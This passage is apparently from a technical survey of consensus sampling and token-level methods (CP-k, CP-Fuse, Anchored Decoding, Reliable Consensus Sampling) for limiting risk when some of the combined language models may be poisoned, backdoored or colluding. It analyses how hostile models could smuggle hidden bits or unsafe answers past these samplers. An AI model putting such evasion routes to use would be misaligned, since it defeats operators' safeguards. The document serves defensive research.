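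Training the models on different data protects against poisoned documents. An operator who trains the models can put each document into the training data of at most k − s of them, so that no single document can corrupt more than k − s models. Each model then learns from (k − s)/k of the data on average, which is a third for three models with s = 2 and 40 per cent for five with s = 3. With two models and s = 1, this is the split into halves that Vyas and colleagues use. This is the most expensive option because the operator has to keep copies of the same text together and divide the base models' data in the same way. Dividing the data also tends to reduce overlap between the models.

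Training models with different methods protects against a fault in one method, such as a reward that encourages the same bad habit in every model trained with it. There is less evidence that it makes other failures independent. Preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough to do this, and that the link between accuracy and shared mistakes is stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

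Of the options, giving copies of one model different system instructions (the standing directions that come before the user's prompt) takes the fewest resources. It also usually changes the output's wording less than using different models would. Kalai and colleagues suggest having different instructions guard against different harms. But this may not stop a backdoor in the weights, because every copy contains it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study of combined models in which the choice of models affected reliability far more than the prompting did.

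Changing a model's instructions can suppress a trait it picked up in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, under its default system instructions, on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. The trained model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about favorite animals under the same instructions, but in only 13 per cent without them, compared with 9 per cent before training. An attacker who expects the instructions to vary could train the model under many different ones, so an operator shouldn't count copies of one model with different instructions as independent models when setting s.

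## Estimating and reducing abstention

When the safe models word their answers differently, the acceptance rate Z falls and the chance of abstaining, (1 − Z)^R, rises. Hostile models can lower Z further, so an operator needs a lower bound on Z that holds whatever those models do.

### A limit on abstention

Kalai and colleagues prove such a limit for the case in which more than half of the models are safe. Let a = k − s be the number of models that may be hostile. Choose any a + 1 of the safe models and let Δ be their overlap. Then Z is at least Δ/s, and the sampler abstains with probability at most

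(1 − Δ/s)^R

The proof takes three steps.

1. For any answer, at most a of the k models give a probability above the s-th smallest. Among the a + 1 chosen models, at least one therefore gives a probability no higher than the s-th smallest. So the s-th smallest is at least as large as the lowest probability among the chosen models.
2. The answer's score is the average of its s smallest probabilities, which is at least the s-th smallest divided by s.
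3. Adding up over all answers gives Z on one side and Δ/s on the other.

Without the safe majority, there would be fewer than a + 1 safe models to choose from. The operator doesn't have to know which a + 1 models overlap most, since the limit holds for the best choice.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2. Z is then at least 0.1, and the sampler abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. This limit is 35 per cent after 10 draws and 1 per cent after 44. In the three-model example from earlier sections, the safe models overlap by 0.9, so Z must be at least 0.45. The true value, 0.4505, is close to this minimum because model 3 gives A, B and C zero probability, which reduces their contribution to Z as much as one model can.

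When the safe majority is large, counting how many of the s smallest probabilities come from safe models gives a better lower bound on Z than the published one. At most a of these probabilities come from hostile models, so at least s − a come from safe ones, and Z is at least (s − a)/s times the overlap of all the safe models. For example, with seven identical safe models and two hostile ones, the published bound is 1/7, which allows abstention in up to 46 per cent of cases after five draws. The bound from counting is 5/7, which allows up to 0.2 per cent.

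### Why overlap falls with length

Both limits are useless if the safe models hardly overlap, which can happen even when they differ only slightly on each token. The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures the overlap between two models' predictions for the next token. To compute it, we multiply the two models' probabilities for each possible token, take the square root, and add up the results. The coefficient is 1 for identical models. If one model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.64 and 0.36, it is 0.99.

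The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so the overlap is never more than the coefficient. If each token is independent of the ones before it, the coefficient for a whole answer is the product of the coefficients for its tokens. For an answer of 500 tokens, each with a coefficient of 0.99, the overlap is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066.

If we add a third model that gives zero probability to every answer the two safe models would produce, and set s to 2, Z is half the overlap, or at most 0.0033. The sampler then needs at least 211 draws to answer half the time, and the guaranteed limit on risk rises to 211 times the safe models' average risk. The next table shows the same calculation for other lengths.

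| Tokens | Overlap at most | Draws needed to answer half the time, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 4 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 211 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 32,000 |
| 2,000 | 2 in a billion | 740 million |

The true overlap can be worse than the coefficient's upper bound. For 500 tokens with the two-way choice above, it is about 0.0014, roughly a fifth of that bound.

A synthetic test by Kalai and colleagues shows that the problem is mild for short outputs. One safe source produced 64 fair random bits, and the other produced 64 bits that were each 1 with probability 0.52. The two sources overlap by about 0.87. If the strings were 100 times as long, the overlap would be about 0.11, even though the sources would differ no more on any single bit.

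### Whether good models adapt

The independence assumption is the weak point of this argument. Kalai and colleagues reply that a good model continues in the style in which its answer began, as in the earlier example with 20 optional commas. Suppose two models choose a style at the start with different probabilities but write identically when they have chosen the same style. Their overlap then depends only on the first choice, not on the answer's length.

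The reply holds only if the models write identically after the choice. If they still differ slightly on which example to give or which synonym to use, so that each token has a coefficient of 0.999, the overlap is at most 0.61 after 500 tokens and 0.0067 after 5,000. Adaptation slows this fall by removing one source of disagreement, but it stops the fall only if the models don't differ in any other way.

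The evidence on current models mostly points to low overlap. Besides the direct measurements by Vyas and colleagues, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) provides indirect evidence. It reports that a classifier trained to recognise which model had written a text was highly accurate across many combinations of models. This limits overlap because two distributions that overlap a lot can't be reliably told apart. Given equal numbers of texts from two models with average overlap Δ, the best possible classifier is right with probability at most 1 − Δ/2. If a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, the models' average overlap is at most 0.1.

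The classifier also beat chance using only the first few tokens when the models had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This matters for the reply about adaptation because whole answers can't overlap more than their opening tokens do. Two models that nearly always open differently will abstain, however well each then keeps to its own style.

Copies of one base model can abstain much less often. Narang and colleagues trained two copies on number sequences that carried a hidden preference, for pandas in one copy's data and eagles in the other's. Both copies also trained on the same examples of answers that end in a joke. Consensus sampling rarely abstained on this pair, but it let through more of the animal preferences than the team's own token-by-token method.

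### Measuring overlap

An operator can measure whether long answers from independently built models overlap enough. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies a distance between models that, for two models, equals 1 minus their overlap. Its method translates into the following steps.

1. Draw an answer from the first model.
2. Divide the second model's probability for that answer by the first model's. If the result is above 1, replace it with 1.
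3. Repeat with new answers and average the results. The average estimates the overlap.

For models 1 and 2 in the three-model example, the capped ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for A and 1 for B, C and X. Model 1 produces A half the time, so the average ratio is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, which is the overlap.

About 600 answers are enough to estimate the overlap to within 0.05 with 90 per cent confidence, regardless of answer length or vocabulary size. A tiny overlap requires more answers because an error of 0.05 would be too large. At an overlap of 0.0066, for example, about 15,000 answers give a typical error of 10 per cent of the true value. Price and colleagues prove that no method with access to next-token probabilities can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

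Developers more often compare models by KL divergence, the average log-ratio of their probabilities, because they can compute it for each token and add up the results. But it becomes infinite if one model gives zero probability to a token that the other might produce, and truncation routinely causes this. Overlap stays finite, but it can't be added up across tokens, so developers can't work out the overlap of whole answers from token-level figures without an assumption such as independence.

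One could settle the dispute about length by drawing long answers from models that come from different developers but share a tokenizer, and recording the capped ratio after 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on. Averaging the ratios at each length gives the overlap at that length. If the logarithm of the overlap keeps falling in a straight line, the independent-token calculation is a good approximation. If it levels off, Kalai and colleagues are right about adaptation. Price and colleagues used their method mainly to compare different programs that run the same model, which doesn't answer this question.

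For a particular sampler, the operator can estimate Z directly instead of using overlap, by averaging the acceptance probability over many draws. The operator should do this separately for each kind of prompt, because an average across all prompts can understate abstention. If Z is 0.9 for half of the prompts and zero for the rest, the average of 0.45 gives a predicted abstention rate of 5 per cent with five draws, but the true rate is 50 per cent.

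Second, hostile models may behave normally during the test and start blocking answers later. To allow for this, the operator can set the scores of each possible group of *a* models to zero in turn, recompute the average from the same draws, and plan for the lowest result.

### Constrained answers

The simplest way to raise overlap is to ask for answers that leave little room for variation, such as the yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and factual identifications that Kalai and colleagues mention. If two safe models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to "yes", their overlap is 0.9. Even if a third model always blocks the likelier answer, eight draws bring the probability of abstention below 1 per cent.

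*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows that models agree less often on harder questions. The four models in its panel, each from a different family, all gave the same final answer to 93.5 per cent of problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and to 85.0 per cent in MATH-500. The rate fell to 53.4 per cent on OlympiadBench and 33.3 per cent on AIME 2024, which are both sets of competition problems. The probability that four independent draws coincide is never more than the models' overlap, so each rate estimates a lower bound on the panel's average overlap.

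Requiring only three of the four models to agree raised the agreement rate on AIME from 33.3 to 50.0 per cent. Agreement fell as the problems became harder, so a sampler built this way will abstain most on the questions where users most want help. Even when the panel was unanimous, its answers were right only 76.9 per cent of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### A small model that sets the wording

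For free text, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards one *canonical distribution* for each prompt. They would base it on a small model that writes the text using knowledge from the large models. The small model's limited abilities make it unlikely to plant a hidden message or a subtle flaw.

In one version, each large model writes a short hint, and the small model answers the prompt with the hint attached. The small model with each hint counts as one of the k models. The program should collect the hints before it starts drawing, so that each answer's probability is the small model's probability given a fixed hint. Overlap is high if the hints agree or if the small model words its answers similarly after each hint. A hostile large model controls only one hint. The guarantee requires the small model to remain safe when given the hint from any of the s safe models.

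In the other version, the small model drafts an answer and the large models approve or reject it. Because the large models can only discard drafts, the risk with at most R drafts is at most R times the small model's own risk, even if every large model is hostile. If approval has to be unanimous, one hostile model can block every draft, so a majority vote protects availability better.

In both versions, the answers can be no better than what the small model can write. A gatekeeper's ability to recognise a good program doesn't help if the small model never writes one.

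### Conditioning on validity

A third option for the canonical distribution is the small model's distribution, restricted to a set of valid answers and rescaled. This keeps the small model's wording but drops its bad answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a proof, where the valid answers are the correct proofs.

Overlap would not depend on length if each large model produced exactly the small model's distribution restricted to the drafts it accepts as valid. Suppose one large model accepts 20 per cent of the small model's drafts, another accepts 22 per cent, and 18 per cent are accepted by both. A draft that both accept then has 1/0.20 times its original probability under the first model and 1/0.22 times under the second. The overlap is 0.18/0.22, or 0.82, whether the answers are 10 tokens long or 10,000.

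Restricting the small model to valid answers can also multiply its risk by up to 1/v, where v is the share of its answers that are valid. If the model's original risk is one in a billion and one in a million of its drafts is valid, its restricted risk could be one in a thousand. Drawing from the restricted distribution by trial and error would take a million drafts, on average, for each valid one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the small model would be unlikely to find a valid proof by itself, so a large model would have to learn to imitate the restricted distribution, and they don't say how to train it.

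A pipeline of this kind may sometimes fail to produce an answer. The guarantees still hold if the sampler counts each failure as a draw, but failures add nothing to the overlap. If the safe pipelines produce an answer only 20 per cent of the time, their overlap is at most 0.2, so with three models the limit on abstention can be no lower than 0.9^R.

### Training towards a common distribution

The last proposal for a canonical distribution is to train the large models to stay close to the small one while also meeting other goals. By Pinsker's inequality, if the average natural log-ratio between a trained model and the small model is D over a whole answer, the two overlap by at least 1 − √(D/2). With D at 0.125, each trained model overlaps the small one by at least 0.75, so two trained models overlap each other by at least 0.5. For a 500-token answer, this allows an average log-ratio of only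 0.00025 per token, which is a demanding target, though models can overlap well without meeting it.

Narang and colleagues tested a related method that trains a single new model on what several models agree on. They combined several trained copies of a base model token by token, used the combination to rewrite the answers in the training data, and trained a fresh copy on the rewritten data. Consensus sampling had abstained every time on the pair trained to begin with "Eagle:" and "Topaz:". To combine this pair, they gave each next token the smaller of its two probabilities, then rescaled so that the probabilities summed to one. The new model answered all 320 requests and never used either prefix. In 94 per cent of its answers, it included the joke that both copies had learned to add.

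In the medical experiment, a variant of this method reduced bad advice to between 2.5 and 5.0 per cent of medical answers, even when three of four copies had learned from bad advice. The new model got 86 to 88 per cent of the language task right, compared with 66 per cent for the base model. These are good results for a method that never abstains, but rescaling at each token removes the guaranteed limit on risk, and afterwards the user relies on one model.

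Narang and colleagues also addressed differences in wording directly. They trained one copy to introduce its joke with "Joke:" and another with "Humor:". Taking the minimum for each token preserved the joke in only 5 of 128 answers. They then had each copy propose several short continuations and raised a token's probability when the other copy proposed something with a similar meaning. This preserved the joke in 111 of 128. However, a hostile model's proposals can now raise the probabilities credited to a safe model, which the security proofs in this field assume is impossible.

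### The slack parameter

An operator can also leave the models alone and relax the acceptance test. Kalai and colleagues add a slack parameter L, which changes the acceptance probability for an answer y to

min{1, 2^L × g(y)/f(y)}

where g(y)/f(y) is the usual acceptance probability. Each draw now returns y with probability at most 2^L × g(y). The limit on risk therefore rises from R to 2^L × R times the safe models' average, and a hostile model can pass up to L more bits through each answer. The acceptance rate also rises by a factor of up to 2^L.

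With L = 1 and R = 5 in the three-model example, the sampler accepts every A, B and C it draws. Abstention falls from 5.0 to 0.4 per cent, while the chance of returning X rises from 0.21 to 0.30 per cent. With L = 9, the sampler accepts every draw and returns X a third of the time.

Slack takes less computation than making more draws. In the 500-token example with Z at 0.0033, the sampler needed 211 draws to answer half the time. With L = 5, it might need as few as 7 if few answers reach the maximum acceptance probability of 1. The limit on risk would then be 224 times the safe models' average, almost the same as with 211 draws.

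For long answers, the slack needed soon becomes too large for a useful guarantee. When two models differ as in the 500-token example with two-way choices, a typical answer from one is about 2²⁹ times less likely under the other, so accepting typical answers requires L to be about 29. Even if the safe models' risk is one in a billion, the limit on the risk from a single draw is then 54 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues defend large values of L by arguing that the worst case is too pessimistic. An adversary who doesn't know the safe models' probabilities may be unable to find an unsafe answer to which those models also assign a fairly high probability. They compare using a large L to practice in differential privacy, a method for limiting what can be learned from a model about individual training records, which often works with settings far looser than the theory recommends. The argument is reasonable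 for closed models but weaker when the safe models have public weights, because an attacker can then score candidate answers with the same models that the sampler uses.

### What no sampler can avoid

A better algorithm can't remove the trade-off between safety and abstention. A sampler's worst-case risk factor F is the largest ratio of its probability of returning an answer to the average probability that a group of s models gives that answer, taken over all answers and all such groups. If the sampler never abstains, F is at least 1/Z.

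The result extends to samplers that sometimes abstain. For each answer y, g(y) is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, so the sampler returns y with probability at most F × g(y). The sum of these bounds over all answers is F × Z, so the sampler answers with probability at most F × Z. If it answers with probability t, its factor F is therefore at least t/Z, which is 1/Z for a sampler that always answers.

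Consensus sampling reaches this minimum because it returns every answer in proportion to g(y). Any sampler that abstains less often must have a higher worst-case factor. In the 500-token example, where Z is at most 0.0033, a sampler that always answers has a worst-case factor of at least 304.

The theorem assumes that any s of the models could be the safe ones and that the sampler has access only to the models' probabilities. An operator who knows more, such as that a particular model is trustworthy, can do better. The theorem also assumes that the models are fixed, which is why most of the remedies above are meant to change the models' distributions.

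### Reliable Consensus Sampling

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Findings of ACL, July 2026), Cui, Fu and colleagues try to avoid abstention without losing the guarantee. They argue that a sampler must also handle ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and medical diagnosis, where returning nothing is unacceptable. Their method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, is the variant discussed earlier that returns a rejected draw. It makes up to R draws as usual and saves each rejected answer with its acceptance probability. If it rejects all R, it enters a "trace phase".

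1. Sort the rejected answers by acceptance probability and keep the top s, or all of them if R is smaller than s.
2. For each answer kept, add up its k − s largest probabilities.
3. Return the answer with the largest sum.

Cui and colleagues claim that this method always answers, resists hostile models that collude, and remains usable when half of the models are hostile. They also claim that if fewer than half are hostile, its risk is at most k times the safe models' average plus a negligible amount. In cryptography, a negligible amount shrinks faster than one over any power of a chosen security parameter.

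The proof of the last claim requires R to be both large and small. It starts from the limit given earlier, which is R times the safe models' average risk plus a term proportional to (1 − Z)^R. Cui and colleagues let R grow with the security parameter to make the second term negligible, but they also require R to be at most k so that they can replace R with k in the first term. With three models, this allows at most three draws, and in the three-model example (1 − Z)³ is 17 per cent, which is not negligible.

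The following calculation, which is not from the paper, shows the effect by applying the printed algorithm to that example with R = 3. The sampler rejects a draw of X with probability 0.333 and a draw of A, B or C with probability 0.2165 in total. X has the lowest acceptance probability, so it is among the top two of three rejected draws only if it was drawn at least twice. When it is, step 3 selects it, because model 3 gives X a probability of 1 and no model gives A, B or C more than 0.5.

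| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three draws rejected, exactly two of them X | 3 × 0.333² × 0.2165 = 0.0720 |
| All three draws rejected, all of them X | 0.333³ = 0.0369 |
| X accepted in the normal way | 0.0019 |
| X returned | 0.1108 |

Reliable Consensus Sampling therefore returns X 11.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.19 per cent for ordinary consensus sampling. The claimed limit is three times 0.1 per cent, or 0.3 per cent, plus a negligible amount. The 11.1 per cent figure counts repeated draws separately, as the sorting step in the printed algorithm implies. Merging them would raise the figure to 12.9 per cent.

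Adding models doesn't fix the proof, because hostile models can then reduce Z as fast as R grows. Suppose 51 of 101 models are identical, never return X, and split their probability evenly between two safe answers. The other 50 always return X. With s = 51, Z is 1/51. Even with R at its maximum of 101, the sampler enters the trace phase with probability (50/51)¹⁰¹, or 13.5 per cent, and this stays about the same for any larger number of models with a safe majority of one. The trace phase then returns X if at most 50 of the 101 rejected draws are safe answers, which happens slightly more than half the time. By this calculation, which is also not in the paper, the method returns X about 7 per cent of the time, although the safe models' risk is zero and consensus sampling would never return X.

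The cause is step 3. Cui and colleagues chose to sum the largest probabilities because this ignores the very low probabilities that hostile models may give to safe answers. But k − s hostile models can also raise the k − s largest probabilities for an unsafe answer to any level, so consensus sampling leaves those probabilities out of its score.

The simulations described earlier show that the new method does better on the measure Cui and colleagues chose. They took requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests, and created hostile models by altering the safe models' distributions. They set R to one more than the security parameter and repeated each experiment 8,000 times. The two methods took about the same time to respond. The next table shows the share of returned answers that came from a safe model, calculated from their results.

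| Simulated group | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half hostile | 72% | 83% |
| Half hostile | 58% | 81% |
| Hostile models collude | 9% | 68% |

Reliable Consensus Sampling does better in every row, and by a wide margin under collusion. But the source of an answer is a weak guide to its risk. Consensus sampling readily accepts an answer from a hostile model only if enough other models could also have produced it. The trace phase makes no such check. In the three-model example with R = 3, Reliable Consensus Sampling returns an answer from a safe model in 89 per cent of requests, compared with 83 per cent for consensus sampling, but it also returns X about 60 times as often. Cui and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether any answer was harmful, so their experiments can't detect this difference.

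They also describe a compromise in which the sampler flips a coin after R rejections to decide whether to abstain or enter the trace phase. A fair coin would reduce the chance of X in the example from 11.1 to 5.6 per cent.

A separate feedback algorithm is designed to remove hostile models over time. When someone later finds that a returned answer was unsafe, the algorithm identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and excludes that model from similar prompts. In the simulations, about 90 per cent of the models it identified were hostile. This could help with harm that eventually becomes visible, such as a security flaw that someone exploits, but not with a hidden message that nobody ever discovers.

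## Keeping a strong model close to a trusted one, token by token

Consensus sampling assumes that nobody knows which models are safe, but sometimes an operator does know. A small model trained only on vetted text may be trustworthy but write poorly, while a much larger model writes well but may have learned things it shouldn't repeat. The operator wants to use the strong model while limiting how far its output can depart from the trusted one's. The methods for doing this come from copyright protection, where the harm is reproducing a protected work.

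### Near access-freeness

In a US copyright case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues build on this test. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt, its output distribution diverges by at most k bits from that of a safe model, meaning one that never had access to the work.

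The two measures of divergence both use log₂(p(y)/q(y)), where p is the model, q is the safe model and y is an answer. The max-ratio measure is the largest value of this logarithm over all answers p can produce. The KL divergence is the average value of the logarithm over answers drawn from p.

The max-ratio measure gives a limit on risk directly. If no ratio exceeds 2^k, then p returns something similar to the protected work at most 2^k times as often as the safe model does. The KL divergence needs an extra condition, because an average can hide a few extreme values. If the log-ratio stays within a fraction ε of its average except in a share δ of draws, the limit is

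2^((1+ε)k) × (the safe model's risk) + δ

Near access-freeness restricts only what a model outputs. A model whose weights contain its entire training set can satisfy the definition as long as it doesn't reproduce protected works. Differential privacy instead limits what can be learned from the model itself about any single training record. Near access-freeness also allows a leak of a few bits, which could be a serious breach of privacy but is too little to count as copying.

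Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues train just two models on separate halves of the data. If a work can appear in up to m documents, they divide the data into m + 1 parts so that at least one part doesn't contain it. They also suggest training a safe model on a small, carefully checked "golden dataset", which could serve as the trusted model for every work.

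### Two algorithms for whole answers

The copyright method described earlier, called CP-Δ, uses the rescaled minimum for the max-ratio measure and the rescaled geometric mean for the KL divergence. Chan and colleagues show that, of all possible distributions, the rescaled minimum has the smallest worst-case ratio to the models it combines, and the rescaled geometric mean has the smallest average KL divergence from them. With the minimum, k is at most log₂(1/Z), where Z is the models' overlap. With the geometric mean of two models, k is at most 2 log₂(1/BC), where BC is their Bhattacharyya coefficient.

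With s = 1, the answers that consensus sampling returns have the same distribution as those from CP-Δ with the minimum. But CP-Δ never abstains, so its risk can reach 1/Z times the safe model's, however large 1/Z is, while consensus sampling limits the risk to R times the safe model's.

CP-k, the other algorithm, suits the case of one strong model and one trusted one.

1. Draw an answer y from the strong model p.
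2. Compute log₂(p(y)/q(y)) for each safe model q.
3. Return y if none of these values exceeds a threshold k. Otherwise discard y and draw again.

Suppose the strong model returns a memorised text with probability 0.3 and the trusted model returns it with probability 0.001, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 300. Suppose also that the ratio for every other text is below 8. With k = 3, CP-k allows ratios up to 2³ = 8, so it never returns the memorised text.

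A sharp threshold treats answers just below it very differently from answers just above it. A smoother version accepts an answer with probability min{1, 2^k × q(y)/p(y)}, using the safe model that gives the lowest value. In the example, it accepts the memorised text in 2.7 per cent of the draws that produce it, and 1.1 per cent of the returned answers are that text. Both versions guarantee that an answer's probability is at most 2^k/ν times the safe model's, where ν is the share of draws that the algorithm accepts. For the smooth version in the example, this limit is 8/0.708, or 11.3, times the safe model's probability.

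Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They added many copies of two other images, which together made up about 2 per cent of the training data, and treated both as protected. A model trained on all the data reproduced both. With k = 500, CP-k accepted 96.5 per cent of the images drawn, and none of 2,000 samples from it was a copy. The threshold cleanly separated the copies from all other images because their log-ratios fell into two distinct groups.

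Vyas and colleagues argue that a ratio of 2⁵⁰⁰ still protects against exact copies, because a typical image of this size has a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. Even after multiplying by 2⁵⁰¹, the chance of an exact copy is below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. Their argument assumes that the safe model treats the protected image like any other, and it doesn't cover near-copies, which are much more numerous. The measured success is therefore more informative than the bound, though it concerns only two heavily repeated images.

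### What the language experiment measured

Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 125 million and 350 million parameters on separate parts of a web text dataset. They applied CP-Δ to each next-token distribution instead of to whole answers. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals, probably because averaging two models removes some of their individual errors.

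With the minimum, the average k was 0.508 bits per token for the smaller pair and 0.228 for the larger. These values are 13 and 7 per cent of the average entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. With the geometric mean, the average k was 0.166 bits per token for the smaller pair and 0.058 for the larger.

Kalai and colleagues cite these experiments when they warn that even harmless models may overlap very little. But the figures describe single tokens, and the overlap of whole answers can be much larger than the result of multiplying them. At 0.228 bits per token, a 500-token answer could have a ratio of up to 2¹¹⁴. The earlier example gives a similar figure. In it, two models repeatedly choose between two tokens, one with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the other with 0.64 and 0.36. Their overlap is 0.86 per token, so applying the rescaled minimum to each of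 500 tokens can make an answer up to 2¹⁰⁹ times as likely as it is under one of the models. The overlap of their whole answers is about 0.0014, so applying the rule to whole answers limits the ratio to about 700. However, a whole-answer sampler would need more computing time, with about 700 draws for each answer it accepts.

Vyas and colleagues also argue that protection improves with length, because k per token is much smaller than the entropy per token. They call this a crude interpretation, and it depends on k staying near its average, which is least likely in memorised passages. Suppose one model has memorised a passage and gives each next token a probability of 0.99. The other model never saw the passage and gives each of those tokens 1/8. Both divide the remainder among the other tokens in the same proportions. The sampler takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each token, which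 gives 0.125 for the memorised token and 0.01 for all others together. After rescaling, it picks the memorised token 93 per cent of the time and copies 20 tokens in a row 21 per cent of the time. The model that never saw the passage would copy them about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

### Why combining tokens differs from combining answers

The problem also appears in answers of only two tokens. Two models both begin with "a" 60 per cent of the time and "b" 40 per cent. After "b", both always write "z". After "a", model 1 writes "x" 99 per cent of the time and "y" otherwise, while model 2 does the reverse. The last two columns of the table show the rescaled minimum applied to whole answers and to each token.

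| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Whole answers | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a x | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.300 |
| a y | 0.006 | 0.594 | 0.015 | 0.300 |
| b z | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.971 | 0.400 |

When the rule is applied token by token, the sampler chooses "a" 60 per cent of the time because the models agree at that point. They disagree about what follows "a", but by then the sampler cannot go back to "b". For each of the two continuations, the lower of the two models' probabilities is 0.01, and rescaling raises both to one half. If "a x" is an unsafe answer that only model 1 favors, the sampler returns it 50 times as often as model 2 would.

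The sampler could avoid this by abstaining at each token with the missing probability, instead of rescaling. It would then return "a x" 0.6 per cent of the time. But in the example with 500 two-way choices, it would finish an answer only about once in 2¹⁰⁹ attempts.

Chan and colleagues demonstrate the difference with GPT-2. They gave the model two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions likely under both. They generated 200 completions and scored each by multiplying the two probabilities, once token by token and once for whole completions. Token-by-token scoring favored vague completions such as "a great guy", whose early words suit both prompts. Whole-completion scoring favored "Carl Sagan", a physicist who was also an author. The whole-completion scores had a correlation of 0.958 with GPT-2's probabilities after the prompt "My favorite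 physicist and author is", compared with 0.090 for the token-by-token scores.

Sequential Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method, samples from the whole-answer combination by developing several partial texts side by side instead of drawing thousands of complete answers.

1. Start with M empty texts of equal weight.
2. Extend each text by one symbol, drawn from a distribution that is easy to sample, such as the token-by-token combination.
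3. Divide the combined score of the longer text by the score it had before the extension and by the probability of the symbol drawn. Multiply the text's weight by the result.
4. If a few texts hold most of the weight, draw M new ones from the current set in proportion to their weights. This duplicates the promising texts and drops the others.
5. When all the texts are complete, pick one in proportion to its weight.

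In the two-token example, texts that begin with "a" get a final weight of 0.02, and "b z" gets a final weight of 1. Of 100 texts, about 30 will be "a x", 30 "a y" and 40 "b z", with total weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 40. The sampler then picks "b z" about 97 per cent of the time, as it should.

The correction works only if the set contains some good texts. Without the redrawing in step 4, the chance of returning "a x" in this example is 30 per cent with one text, 18 per cent with two and 2.2 per cent with ten. It approaches the correct 1.5 per cent as the number of texts grows. Chan and colleagues cite a proof that the number needed for a good approximation by weighting alone grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the desired distribution and the one the texts are drawn from. For long answers from models that differ at every token, that number can become impractically large.

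This method is weaker for safety than consensus sampling because it cannot abstain. If all M texts are unsafe, it returns one of them. Even a perfect approximation would reproduce the rescaled distribution, whose risk can be up to 1/Z times the safe model's. The method's strength is quality. Chan and colleagues report that rules that favor agreement, such as the product, consistently beat averaging on their text tasks, and that using more texts can improve results further.

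### CP-Fuse

Another way to control a token-by-token sampler is to track how far the text has already drifted. CP-Fuse (Abad et al., 2025) does this for two models trained on separate parts of the data. According to He et al., it first takes the log-ratio between the sampler's probability for the text so far and each model's. To each log-ratio it adds the KL divergence of the sampler's next-token distribution from that model's, and it chooses the distribution that minimizes the larger of the two totals.

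If the text so far is much more likely under model 1 than under model 2, model 2 has the larger total, so it has more influence over the next token. This makes it harder to continue a passage that only one model has memorised. But CP-Fuse assumes that an operator can split the copyrighted material between two equally good models, which is rarely possible when someone else trained them. The operator also can't set how much divergence to allow.

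### Anchored Decoding

Anchored Decoding, which He and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lets the operator set that limit. It combines a strong but "risky" model with a trusted "safe" one, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, it looks for the distribution closest to the strong model's that is still within an allowed distance of the trusted model's. It measures both distances by KL divergence.

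If the strong model's distribution is already within the budget, the sampler uses it unchanged. If the budget is zero, it uses the trusted model's distribution. In all other cases, the solution is a weighted geometric mean:

p(token) ∝ strong(token)^β × trusted(token)^(1−β)

where β is between 0 and 1. To see why, attach a penalty λ to the distance from the trusted model and minimise

KL(p, strong) + λ × KL(p, trusted)

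If we write out both averages and collect the logarithms, this sum becomes (1 + λ) times the KL divergence between p and the rescaled geometric mean with β = 1/(1 + λ), plus a constant. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the sum is smallest when p equals that mean. A short numerical search then finds the β that uses exactly the available budget.

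Suppose the strong model gives a memorised word a probability of 0.99, the trusted model gives it 0.01, and both give the rest to one other word. The strong model's distribution is 6.5 bits from the trusted one's. With a budget of 1 bit, β is about 0.4, and the sampler picks the memorised word 28 per cent of the time.

### How the token budgets add up

The token budgets limit the KL divergence of the whole answer because KL divergences add along a text. For two tokens, the total is the divergence of the first token plus the divergence of the second, averaged over the first tokens the sampler might draw. If every token's divergence stays within its budget after every possible beginning, the total can't exceed the sum of the budgets. A budget of k per token over at most T tokens therefore gives a total budget of K = k × T.

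This holds even if the strong model is hostile, as long as the program draws the tokens itself and uses the trusted model's true probabilities. He and colleagues acknowledge that solving the problem one token at a time may not give the best distribution over whole answers within the same total budget.

The models agree on most tokens and differ sharply on a few, so the sampler carries unused budget forward instead of giving every token an equal allowance. It also deducts a "prefix debt" at the start if the strong model seems to have memorised the prompt. To calculate the debt, it takes the log-ratio of the strong model's probability to the trusted model's for each token of the prompt, replaces negative values with zero, and averages the five largest. The opening line of a famous novel produces a much larger debt than an ordinary request.

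The budget available at token t is then k × t, minus what the sampler has already spent, minus the debt, or zero if the result is negative. In the next table, the allowance is 2 per token and the debt is 5.

| Token | Allowance so far | Spent earlier | Available | Spent now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
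| 6 | 12 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

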